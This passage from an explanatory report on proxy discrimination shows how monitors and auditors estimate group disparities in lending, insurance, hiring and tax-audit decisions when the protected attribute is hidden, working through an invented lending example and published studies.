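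The other half of the framework alters a flagged feature so that a firm doesn't have to delete it. A second model uses the remaining features to learn a correction for each person. Its training penalizes corrections that leave any range of values too revealing of group membership or that change the feature too much. In Californian census data, people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the category "some other race". One version of the correction reduced that category's share of the most revealing range from 29% to 16%, against a base rate of 12%, and kept about three quarters of what education added to a model's ability to predict income.

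Sharma's method needs recorded or estimated groups to run the test and train the correction, but the finished decision model never receives them. A good test result after correction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the correction is trained to pass an approximation of the same test. The remaining features could still reveal the group in combination. Sharma acknowledges this limit. The paper also discloses that the lending company Upstart employs Sharma, funded the work and has patents pending on some of it.

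### Association and influence together

Neither the BER test nor Sharma's checks whether the policy uses what the data reveal about the protected group. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, break a model's program into intermediate steps and flag any step whose result is strongly enough associated with the protected group and has enough influence on the final decision.

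For association they use

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z),

where *X* is the result of the step, *Z* is the group and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The score runs from 0 for no association to 1 when each perfectly predicts the other. Knowing someone's postcode leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about their group, and the reverse is also true. The uncertainty about both together is 1.72 bits, so postcode scores 1 − 1.44/1.72 ≈ 0.16.

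For influence, they pick two people at random, give one person's value to the other, and calculate how often the decision changes:

influence = Pr(decision with own value ≠ decision with the other person's value).

To calculate this for the lending agent, we need to know how it chooses among applicants from the same postcode. Suppose it uses the last digit of the application number, approving people from postcode 0 if the digit is 7 or lower and people from postcode 1 if the digit is 3 or lower. Two random applicants have different postcodes half the time. When they do, replacing one applicant's postcode with the other's changes the decision for four digits out of ten (4 to 7), so postcode's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

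Now add a third feature to the files, the applicant's usual grocery shop. It points to the right group 90% of the time, but the agent ignores it. If the auditor sets both thresholds at 0.1, the results are as follows:

| Feature | Association with group | Influence on decision | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.16 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Last digit of application number | 0 | 0.40 | No |
| Grocery shop | 0.36 | 0 | No |

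The digit is not a sensible basis for a loan decision, but it isn't a proxy for the group. The shop would be a strong proxy if the agent used it.

The auditor needs the group only to calculate the association, because influence depends on the program and the applicants' other data. But an auditor without the group column would know only that postcode and the digit both influence the result, and might reasonably worry more about the digit.

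Inspecting the inside of the program also detects proxy use that has been deliberately hidden. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that favours white postcodes but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are unlikely to accept. Approval then has no association with race, so comparing approval rates shows no disparity. But the postcode check inside the program still predicts race and affects decisions.

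The method also avoids some false alarms. If a bank selects people from two postcodes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, a person's postcode predicts their race, but whether they live in one of the two selected postcodes doesn't. Datta and colleagues therefore measure association in both directions, so that they flag only the information a step extracts from a feature, not everything the feature could reveal.

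To get this precision, the auditor needs the program itself, representative data with group labels, and an honest owner. The method works on models that an auditor can write out as explicit calculations, such as decision trees and logistic regression. It would be much harder to apply to a large language model, whose billions of weights don't divide neatly into meaningful steps.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, offers a compromise that trains a classifier to predict people's groups from feature attributions. These are estimates of how much each feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. For the lending agent's approval rates, postcode adds 20 points for people in postcode 0 and subtracts 20 in postcode 1, so the classifier would reach an AUC of 0.8. If the agent ignored postcodes, the attributions would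 all be zero and the AUC would be 0.5. The grocery shop wouldn't affect the result in either case. Unlike Datta and colleagues' method, this test can be done by running the model repeatedly, without reading its code, but it relies on accurate attributions.

### Measuring proxy discrimination in prices

Insurers face a version of the problem in which the output is a price and some differences between customers are legitimate. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, start from μ(x, d), the expected cost of a customer with features *x* in group *d*. An insurer that leaves out the group ends up with the price

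μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) Pr(d | x).

The last factor is the problem because it amounts to guessing the customer's group from their features and charging accordingly. Lindholm and colleagues treat a price as free of proxy discrimination if it has the form c + Σ_d v_d μ(x, d), where *c* and the weights *v_d* are the same for every customer, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. Their measure, PD, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average squared distance from the actual price to the nearest price of this form, divided by the variance of the actual price.

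In their worked example, a feature *X* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of belonging to group 1 equals *X*, and the expected cost is ½ + *X* + *D*, where *D* is 1 for group 1 and 0 for group 0. Without the group, the price becomes ½ + 2*X*. *X* enters this price twice, once for its own effect on costs and once as a guess about the group. The nearest acceptable price is 1 + *X*, and PD is ¼. A customer with an *X* of 0.9 pays 2.3 instead of the acceptable 1.9. *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* (2025) has a similar measure for individual customers, called proxy vulnerability, which is the difference between premiums that ignore the sensitive attribute and premiums that take it into account.

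The lending agent does much worse if we treat its approval rate as a price. Everyone is equally creditworthy, so μ(x, d) is the same for everybody and the only acceptable policy is a uniform approval rate. All the variation between postcodes is therefore proxy discrimination, and PD is 1. Lindholm and colleagues measure the disparity separately, as the share of the variance in prices that group membership explains, which for the agent is 0.0144/0.04 = 0.36.

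To estimate μ(x, d), the auditor needs the attribute and records of what customers cost. Lindholm and colleagues applied their measures to real insurance data and found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) found only weak effects for gender in two other insurance data sets. The paper splits the effect of changing a customer's features into a direct part, which works through expected costs, and a proxy part, which works through the gender inferred from those features. In one of the data sets, with about 172,500 records, changing a single feature typically moved the predicted premium by 9.6% of the average premium through the direct part and 0.24% through the proxy part.

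The same data show why a price gap is a poor guide to proxy use. Women had slightly higher expected claims than men with otherwise identical features. One influential category was more common among women but was associated with fewer claims. Using it as a proxy for gender raised the price for people in that category, partly offsetting their discount. Abootalebi and colleagues conclude that any proxy discrimination in this portfolio would narrow the price gap between men and women, so an auditor who investigated only large gaps could miss it.

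### Proxies made of many features

Checks on individual features can miss weak cues like the 25 in the previous section. Each value of a 60% cue is only 1.5 times as common in one group as in the other, so every cue passes Sharma's test with B set at 3. The majority vote of all 25 would fail it easily. A single cue scores less than 0.02 on Datta and colleagues' association measure, while the vote scores about 0.24.

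Datta and colleagues' test can detect the vote if the program calculates it as a single step. It can also regroup the terms of a sum to find a proxy spread across several of them. But they acknowledge that many expressions, each with a weak influence, could together have a large influence without triggering the test. Searching every combination soon becomes impractical, since 25 features have more than 33 million subsets.

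Feldman and colleagues' classifier avoids this problem by using all the features at once, but a rich enough data set may then fail the test regardless of how the lender uses it. It is probably most useful to test the combinations of features that the policy actually calculates, which makes access to the model very valuable even to an auditor who has the attribute. Without that access, an auditor can still compare outcomes, which captures the combined effect of every proxy, however many features it involves.

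### Gaps that averages hide

An outcome test can still fail if it pools decisions that should be tested separately. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose models screen applicants by how they play online games. The games don't overtly record race, and pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before using it.

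Pooled across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and White rates, is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Earlier research from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and counted it as disadvantaging a group only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the positions they could test, about 10.6% disadvantaged Black applicants and 5.3% disadvantaged Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants.

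Bana explained the mechanism to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that 100 people from each group apply for each job:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
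| Warehouse | 50% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Finance | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the pooled figures are equal. Pooling can also create a gap where no employer has treated the groups differently, if one group applies mostly for jobs that reject most applicants.

Even grouping positions into broad occupations hid most of the problem. Of the occupations Bommasani and colleagues examined, only architecture and engineering had pooled ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants. They recommend that auditors test each position separately. That seems right, but smaller samples make real gaps harder to distinguish from luck, as with the 25 applicants from each group. Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. The 10.6% figure includes a correction for these, without which it would be 17.6%.

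These results show disparities, but not that the models used gameplay as a proxy for race without a good reason. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict performance at work. They also had no record of race for about 60% of applicants, and no names from which to estimate it. Following official guidance, they left out any position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so they expect their figures to understate the problem.

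## What a monitor cannot establish without the attribute

Every test in the previous section uses the group column. Without that column, collecting more decisions helps a monitor answer some questions, but it doesn't help measure the gap between groups, because different gaps can produce exactly the same records.

Statisticians call this a failure of identification. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would fit only one value of it. If several values would still fit, the quantity is unidentifiable, and a bigger sample doesn't help. The auditor with only 25 applicants from each group had a milder problem and could solve it by waiting for more applications.

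### Three worlds with the same log

Suppose the monitor's log lists each applicant's postcode and the lending agent's decision. It contains 400 approvals out of 500 in postcode 0 and 200 out of 500 in postcode 1. Suppose also that the agent may now use fields that the log omits, such as the applicant's usual grocery shop, so it can treat neighbours differently. The log then fits at least three worlds:

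| | 0-point world | 24-point world | 40-point world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A approved, postcode 0 | 300 of 400 (75%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Group B approved, postcode 0 | 100 of 100 (100%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Group A approved, postcode 1 | 0 of 100 (0%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Group B approved, postcode 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 140 of 400 (35%) |
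| Group A approved, whole town | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Group B approved, whole town | 60% | 48% | 40% |

In all three worlds, the agent approves 400 people in one postcode and 200 in the other. The 24-point world is the original example. In the 40-point world, the agent also favours group A within each postcode, by 25 points. In the 0-point world, it favours group B within each postcode by just enough to cancel the effect of where people live.

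The monitor therefore can't tell whom the agent treats worst. In the 40-point world, the agent treats group B residents of postcode 1 worst, while in the 0-point world it treats group A residents of that postcode worst, refusing all of them. Seeing a million applications in the same proportions would not make the two worlds easier to tell apart.

A monitor could reasonably think the 0-point world less likely than the others, because it looks contrived, but only by drawing on knowledge from outside the log. Using the log alone, the monitor could not refute a lender who disagreed.

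### How far the log narrows the gap

Some gaps are still impossible. Take a monitor that knows only that the groups are equal in size and that the agent approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. If *a* of those approvals went to group A, then 600 − *a* went to group B, and

gap = *a*/500 − (600 − *a*)/500 = (2*a* − 600)/500.

Neither group can have more than 500 approvals, so *a* lies between 100 and 500 and the gap between −80 and +80 points.

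Suppose the monitor has the log and a census table showing how many members of each group live in each postcode. In postcode 0, the agent refused 100 people, so it must have approved at least 300 of the 400 group A residents and might have approved all of them. In postcode 1, it might have approved anywhere from none to all 100 group A residents. So *a* lies between 300 and 500, and the gap lies between 0 and 80 points. Pedreschi and his co-authors used similar reasoning when they combined decision rules with census data.

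The general rule is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality. If the agent approves a share *y* of a postcode's residents, and a share *s* of the residents belong to group A, then

max(0, *y* + *s* − 1) ≤ share who belong to A and have approval ≤ min(*y*, *s*).

The monitor needs an assumption to narrow this range to a single number. It could assume that decisions depend on postcode alone, so that both groups have the same approval rate within each postcode. Group A would then have 360 approvals (80% of 400 plus 40% of 100), and the gap would be 24 points. The log contains no evidence for this assumption, and it is false in two of the three worlds.

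The width of the range depends on how segregated the town is. In the table below, the approvals in each postcode stay the same, while the share of each group that lives in its main postcode varies.

| Share of each group in its main postcode | Possible gaps | Gap if decisions depend on postcode alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −60 to 60 points | 0 points |
| 70% | −20 to 80 points | 16 points |
| 80% | 0 to 80 points | 24 points |
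| 90% | 20 to 60 points | 32 points |
| 95% | 30 to 50 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 40 points | 40 points |

At 80% the lower limit is exactly zero. If the town were slightly more segregated, a monitor with the census table could prove, without knowing any applicant's group, that group B fared worse. It couldn't rule out a gap in group B's favour in a slightly less segregated town.

Crude redlining is easier to prove without the group column than a subtler policy that refuses only some people in each area. If a lender approved everyone in postcode 0 and nobody in postcode 1, everyone in a postcode would have the same outcome, so a monitor could calculate the lender's 60-point gap exactly from the census table.

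### Combining two datasets

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives the general theory for an auditor with two datasets. One has decisions and features such as surnames or addresses, but no groups. The other, such as a census, has the same features and the groups, but no decisions. The auditor cannot match individuals across the two. The paper proves that these datasets cannot identify the gap between groups if some people's features leave both their group and their decision uncertain.

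For two groups, they give a formula for the range that amounts to adding up the limits above over all postcodes. In the lending town, it gives a range of 0 to 80 points. Every value in that range fits both datasets, so no analysis of the same data could narrow it without a further assumption.

They tested this on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Applicants had reported their race, so they could hide it in a sample of 14,903 applications and then check the ranges against the true gaps. They linked the sample to data on racial shares by county, by income, or by both. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide, and all those comparing one race with the rest also included zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would have done little to narrow the ranges. Adding income to county barely narrowed them either.

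The method did better on an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Using certain genetic variants that predict both a patient's race and the right dose made the ranges much narrower, but lenders rarely have such informative data.

Kallus and colleagues also show that the gap becomes identifiable if decisions are independent of group among people with the same features. They consider this unrealistic because the two datasets usually share only a few features. An AI policy can meet the condition if the monitor has every field the policy received and none of them is the group, because the policy then cannot distinguish between members of different groups whose files are identical. But the monitor then needs to know the proportion of each group within every combination of fields, which no census tabulates.

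*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) studies this version of the problem. In its example, a bank's model uses savings and occupation, and a census links occupation to ethnicity but has no information about savings. The paper's method generates the possible populations that fit both sources and calculates the gap in each one. In 25,000 simulated cases, each with three yes-or-no variables, the range of calculated gaps always contained the true gap.

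They also suggest using the average of the possible gaps as an estimate. This estimate was almost exactly right on average across all the simulations, but it was typically off by about 15 points in individual cases. The overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out because the researchers generated the populations at random, so the overall accuracy is less reassuring for a real town, whose population is not a random draw. In the lending town, the average of the possible gaps is 40 points, which is right in only one of the three worlds.

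A small amount of group data can narrow the range considerably. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the group of a small sample of people and has only probabilities for the rest, such as the 80% chance that a resident of postcode 1 belongs to group B. They use the probabilities to make two estimates of the gap:

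- Counting each applicant partly towards each group, in proportion to the probabilities, gives 24 points in the lending town.
- Fitting a straight line gives about 67 points. Approval rises by 40 points as the chance of belonging to group A rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 67 points from 0% to 100%.

They prove that the true gap lies between these estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same probability of belonging to group A, those in group A must do better on average, and within each group, people with a higher probability must do better on average. The monitor can use the labelled sample to check these conditions. Both hold in the 40-point world, where the range shrinks from 0–80 points to 24–67. The first fails in the 0-point world, because group B does better within each postcode. A large enough sample would reveal this, so the monitor would know not to use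 the two estimates as limits. On real data, this approach gave ranges up to 5.5 times tighter than earlier methods.

Some questions remain open even when the sensitive attribute is recorded for everyone. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) examines how scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, would have differed if a defendant's race, age or sex had been different. The recorded data give a range of answers rather than a single figure.

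### A theorem about background knowledge

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives a result in logic similar to the statistical argument above. It uses abductive explanations, where an abductive explanation of a decision is a set of facts about a person, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other features are.

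To find proxies, they add background knowledge *K*, a list of constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature *q* is a proxy for the protected attribute *p* if there is some context Φ, which mentions neither *p* nor *q*, such that

- *K* and Φ do not determine *p* by themselves,
- *K*, Φ and a particular value of *q* together imply a particular value of *p*, and
- these conditions don't contradict one another.

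In their example, a set of German credit records includes no woman who was both single and borrowing to buy a car. Among people borrowing for a car, being single therefore implies being a man. One applicant, whom they call Yahya, received a good credit rating, and the explanation for it included his marital status and loan purpose but not his gender. They still count the decision as biased because every real person who fits that explanation is a man.

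The theorem states that there is no proxy if *K* never mentions the protected attribute *p*. The proof is that none of the premises then mentions *p*, so nothing about *p* follows from them. Without the rule about single women, a monitor would find nothing wrong with Yahya's explanation.

"No proxy" here means none that the monitor can derive. Deleting a rule from *K* doesn't change how the credit model treats anyone. The definition is also very narrow because it requires certainty. Postcode 1 is home to 100 members of group A, so living there doesn't imply belonging to group B, and postcode is not a proxy in the lending town even for a monitor that knows everyone's group. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the statistical proxies that cause the 24-point gap, though the widening of the range without the census table is a rough counterpart to it.

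Redacting a column also does not necessarily put a monitor in the position the theorem describes. *K* contains general facts, so the monitor can know that everyone on a certain street belongs to group B even if no applicant's group is on file. A human reviewer who grew up in the town would know this, and a language model may have learned it in training. But someone must have had data on the attribute at some point to establish the fact. Sonna and Grastien, for example, found their rule in records that included gender.

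They also prove a result that affects monitors with the attribute. Suppose a proxy makes it certain that a particular applicant is a man, so an otherwise identical woman cannot exist. A programmer could change the model's decision for this impossible woman without changing its decision for any real applicant. The altered model would fail a test that changes only the recorded gender, while the original could pass it. Such a test can therefore be misleading when proxies are present.

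### What remains visible

A monitor without the group column can still catch an agent that states its motive. If the lending agent writes that it refused an applicant because "people like that" live in postcode 1, the monitor has evidence of motive, which even the full table of approvals would not provide.

A monitor without the attribute can also flag the use of an obviously irrelevant feature, such as postcode in a town where everyone is equally creditworthy. This works less well for features with a legitimate use, such as experience in the earlier hiring example.

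Finally, the monitor can enforce a rule against variables that somebody else has already identified as proxies, such as those on the red lists that some lenders keep. It then relies on an earlier analysis by someone who knew which groups people belonged to or had good reason to guess. Such a list may go out of date when people move, and it is unlikely to include a combination of 25 weak cues.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents software that checks fairness while a system is running, and includes a real example of monitoring by a visible feature, language. The researchers connected the software to a public EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. They compared how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages during December 2025. The automated share was consistently above 90% for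 Italian and English. For German it often fell below 80%, but approached 100% at weekends.

This comparison didn't require data on anyone's nationality or ethnicity. It is good evidence that moderation differs by language, and the weekend pattern suggests that staffing may be one reason. But it doesn't establish how any ethnic group fares, for the same reason that approval rates by postcode don't establish the gap between groups A and B.

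### One decision and thousands

Many monitors review one case at a time, and a single case rarely contains much evidence of discrimination. For example, the original lending agent refuses 52% of applicants from group B, while a fair agent that approves 60% of applicants everywhere would refuse 40% of them. A refusal of someone from group B is therefore only 1.3 times as likely under the original agent as under the fair one.

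If applicants arrive at random, a monitor that knows their groups needs about 150 decisions before the evidence typically favours the original agent over the fair one by 100 to 1. A monitor that knows only their postcodes needs about 53, because approval rates differ more between postcodes (80% and 40%) than between groups (72% and 48%). A monitor that knows neither can never distinguish the two agents, because both approve 60% of applicants overall.

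So hiding the group doesn't delay the discovery that this agent treats postcodes differently. If anything, postcodes are quicker to check than groups. But without knowing who belongs to which group, the monitor can't work out how that treatment affects each one. Even to detect the difference between postcodes, it has to keep a tally across files, which a reviewer who forgets each file after reading it cannot do.

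Runtime monitors keep this kind of tally automatically, running alongside a system and updating their result after each decision. FairMon's basic alarm goes off when the gap in approval rates between two groups, in either direction, exceeds a limit the user sets. Group membership is one of the inputs, and without it the software cannot calculate either group's rate. Its developers acknowledge that fairness monitoring often relies on sensitive demographic data, and they hope to add privacy protections.

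Some alarms also require data on later outcomes. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) monitors COMPAS by comparing its error rates for different groups. In the paper's simplified example, each screening record includes the defendant's group and risk rating, and a later record shows whether the person reoffended. The monitor has only one continuous history, so it must divide that history into separate cases, roughly one per person, before it can estimate probabilities.

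Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, study what a monitor can guarantee from incomplete information. In one of their lending examples, the monitor has access to applicants' groups but not their credit scores. Redaction usually hides the groups instead, which removes the information a monitor needs to measure gaps between them.

They also calculate how the margin of error shrinks as decisions accumulate. In the simplest case, where the monitor can see every state that matters and the lender's behaviour doesn't change, the margin is

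√[(σ²/2*t*) × ln(2/δ)].

Here δ is the acceptable chance of error and σ is the width of the range of possible values, which is 2 for a gap that can range from −1 to 1. For this gap, *t* counts pairs of applicants, one from each group. With δ at 5%, the monitor needs about 128 pairs to reduce the margin to 24 percentage points and about 738 to reduce it to 10. These figures are cautious because the guarantee holds whatever the approval rates are.

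Guarantees require far more data when part of the process is hidden. In a more complicated lending simulation, the monitor would need an estimated trillion observations to reduce its margin of error to 10 points. After 700 million, its best estimate had nearly converged on the true gap, but its guaranteed range still included every possible gap. Most of the difficulty came from a very pessimistic assumption about how long the system might take to settle into its normal pattern, so the result limits what the monitor could prove more than what it could reasonably estimate.

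Even a monitor with the group column cannot rule out a later change in behaviour from past data alone. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show this with a process that produces tails for the first *k* coin tosses and heads on every toss after that. Until the switch, its record is identical to that of a process that always produces tails. A monitor can report the average so far, but it cannot predict the long-run average without an assumption about how the process may change. Likewise, a lender could treat groups equally for 10,000 applications and start discriminating on the next one.

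A firm without group data could still run FairMon's alarm by entering postcodes in place of groups. The alarm would then show a 40-point gap in all three of the worlds above. As a measure of the gap between the groups' overall approval rates, that figure would be correct in the 40-point world, too high in the 24-point world, and a false alarm in the 0-point world.

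## Estimating the hidden attribute from what is left

A monitor that uses postcode in place of group treats everyone in postcode 1 as a member of group B, although one in five belongs to group A. A more careful monitor would treat postcode as evidence about a person's group and combine it with other evidence, such as their name. This is called imputation, and it relies on the same redundant encoding that lets a policy rebuild a deleted attribute.

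The monitor's task is easier than the policy's in one respect, because it only has to estimate how each group fares on average. It can be wrong about many individuals as long as the errors cancel out. Errors related to the decisions don't cancel out, and these cause most of the problems with imputation.

### From a name and address to a probability

US regulators have estimated race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from each group's share of the population and updates that figure using a person's surname and where they live. A later version adds first names. For the lending town, the formula is

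Pr(B | *F*, *S*, *G*) = *w*_B / (*w*_A + *w*_B), where *w*_B = Pr(*F* | B) × Pr(*S* | B) × Pr(*G* | B) × Pr(B),

and *w*_A is the same product for group A. *F* is the first name, *S* the surname and *G* the place of residence.

The calculation is easiest in odds. Take an applicant from postcode 1, with invented figures for the names:

- The groups are equal in size, so the odds that the applicant belongs to group B start at 1 to 1.
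- 80% of group B lives in postcode 1, against 20% of group A, which multiplies the odds by 4.
- Six in 1,000 members of group B have the applicant's surname, against two in 1,000 of group A, which multiplies them by 3.
- Two in 1,000 members of group B have the first name, against four in 1,000 of group A, which halves them.

The final odds are 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

The monitor can make this estimate without knowing the applicant's own group, using only data on other people's groups. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) took its figures for first names from mortgage applications and its figures for surnames and neighbourhoods from census data.

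Multiplying the figures assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each group. Elzayn and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is probably false, and one reason is that relatives often live near one another. If all the group A members with this surname belonged to one extended family living in postcode 1, the surname and address together would be only 2.4 times as common in group B as in group A, instead of 12 times. The applicant's probability of belonging to group B would then be 55%.

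Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, use no outside data on the attribute. They assume that some features depend on a hidden group, sort people into the clusters that best explain those features, and calculate each person's probability of belonging to each cluster. They designed the method for training fairer models. An auditor who used it would still need labels from somewhere to know whether a cluster is a racial group, an age group or something else.

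Regulators used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a large car lender, and Republicans in Congress called the method junk science. Some studies had also found that it exaggerated racial gaps, and Chen and colleagues tried to explain why.

### Labels and weights

A monitor can use the probabilities in two ways. The threshold method assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough, and leaves out everyone else. The weighted method counts each person partly towards each group.

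Suppose the monitor in the lending town uses postcodes alone, so that its probabilities are 80% and 20%. With a threshold of 50%, its labels simply follow the postcodes, so it finds the same 40-point gap as FairMon's alarm. (With a threshold of 90%, it couldn't label anyone.) The weighted method gives

- group A: (0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200) / 500 = 72%
- group B: (0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 200) / 500 = 48%

and therefore the correct gap of 24 points. But the log is the same in all three of the worlds described earlier, so each method gives the same answer in all of them:

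| | True gap | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-point world | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| 24-point world | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| 40-point world | 40 | 40 | 24 |

In the 40-point world, the weighted method misses the agent's favouritism within each postcode.

Chen and colleagues derive the errors of both methods for unlimited data and accurate probabilities. With two groups, the error in the weighted gap works out at

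−E[Cov(member of A, approved | *Z*)] / [Pr(A) × Pr(B)],

where *Z* is the information behind the probabilities, in this case the postcode. The covariance is positive when members of group A do better than members of group B with the same *Z*. In the 40-point world they do better by 25 points in each postcode, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.04. The error is −0.04/0.25, or −16 points.

The weighted method is therefore accurate if people with the same *Z* have the same chance of approval whatever their group, a condition that Kallus and his co-authors considered unrealistic. That condition may well fail when the monitor has only names and postcodes while the policy also has shopping records, so the method can miss discrimination through proxies that the monitor doesn't have.

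For the threshold method, their formula looks more complicated but simplifies. The error in a group's approval rate is

*m*Δ₁ − *e*Δ₂.

Here *m* is the share of people with the group's label who don't belong to the group, and *e* is the share of the group's members who don't get the label. Δ₁ is the approval rate of non-members who get the label, and Δ₂ is the approval rate of members who don't, both relative to the approval rate of correctly labelled members.

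For group A in the original town, *m* and *e* are both 0.2. The outsiders live in postcode 0 and have the same 80% approval rate as their neighbours, so Δ₁ is zero. The missed members live in postcode 1, where the rate is 40%, so Δ₂ is −0.4. The resulting error raises group A's apparent approval rate by 8 points, from 72% to 80%. Group B's apparent rate falls by 8 points in the same way, so the gap between the groups appears to be 40 points instead of 24.

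In this example, Δ₁ measures differences between neighbours, and Δ₂ measures differences between neighbourhoods. Their effects cancel exactly in the 40-point world, but they can also add up. Chen and colleagues imagine a lender that approves more people in a rich neighbourhood than in a poor one, but favours the disadvantaged group within each. The true gap is 10 points, but the threshold method estimates 46.

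They then tried both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 whose applicants had reported their race. They calculated the probabilities from the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract, a small statistical area. The threshold method exaggerated the gaps in approval rates between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. The weighted method understated them because most people lived in tracts where White applicants were approved more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

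A stricter threshold exaggerated the gap more, even though it should make the labels more reliable. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, so the comparison relied more on people in the most segregated areas. But for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the threshold method sometimes overestimated the gap and sometimes underestimated it, while the weighted method underestimated it only slightly.

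### Tax audits without a record of race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race or use it to decide whom to audit. Redaction creates a similar situation, in which neither the policy nor its overseers have access to the attribute. Elzayn and colleagues investigated whether the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more often.

They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000. They estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, with the weighted method and by fitting a straight line. In the lending town, these methods gave 24 and 67 points.

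To check the two conditions under which the true gap lies between these estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records from North Carolina, where many voters had stated their race. On average, Black taxpayers did have higher audit rates than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and audit rates within each race rose with that probability. Voter records from six other states gave similar results.

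| | Weighted estimate | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All taxpayers | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit | 2.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Did not claim it | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

Because audits are rare, these gaps are large in relative terms. By the weighted estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others. Across both estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else. The gap was much wider among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. For people who did not claim it, the North Carolina data didn't clearly confirm both conditions, and the true gap in that state was slightly larger than the straight-line estimate, so the 0.18 points in the table is not a safe upper limit.

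The voter records, which gave the race of some taxpayers in one state, in effect made it possible to monitor audits across the whole country. Without the two conditions, the more general limits that Kallus and his co-authors calculate could not have shown even which group had the higher audit rate.

The researchers also looked for the cause of the gap. Black people who claimed the credit had higher audit rates even compared with others who had underreported similar amounts of tax. Using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, the researchers simulated other ways of deciding which claimants to audit, keeping the overall audit rate at about 1.45%:

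| Which claimants face an audit | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Those the IRS actually chose | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Those with the largest wrongly claimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Those with the most underreported tax of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The last two rows assume perfect knowledge of what each audit would find, but simulations that used predictions showed the same reversal. The main program for auditing these claimants looked for wrongly claimed credits. Such claims often involve a mistake about who may claim a child, which Black claimants made more often. The largest amounts of hidden business income belonged disproportionately to non-Black claimants.

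The IRS had a practical reason to focus on credits. An audit cost about $370 on average if the return had substantial business income, and $23 otherwise. The simulations suggest that the extra tax would more than cover the extra cost, though the agency might have to do fewer audits. The focus on credits doesn't explain the whole gap, since the actual disparity was larger than the one in the second row. Part of the reason may be that the available data were less informative about Black families. For example, birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

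Imputation therefore helped explain the disparity as well as measure it. But the researchers also had the tax returns, most of the data the IRS used to select audits, and a large set of random audits, and few outside monitors have comparable data.

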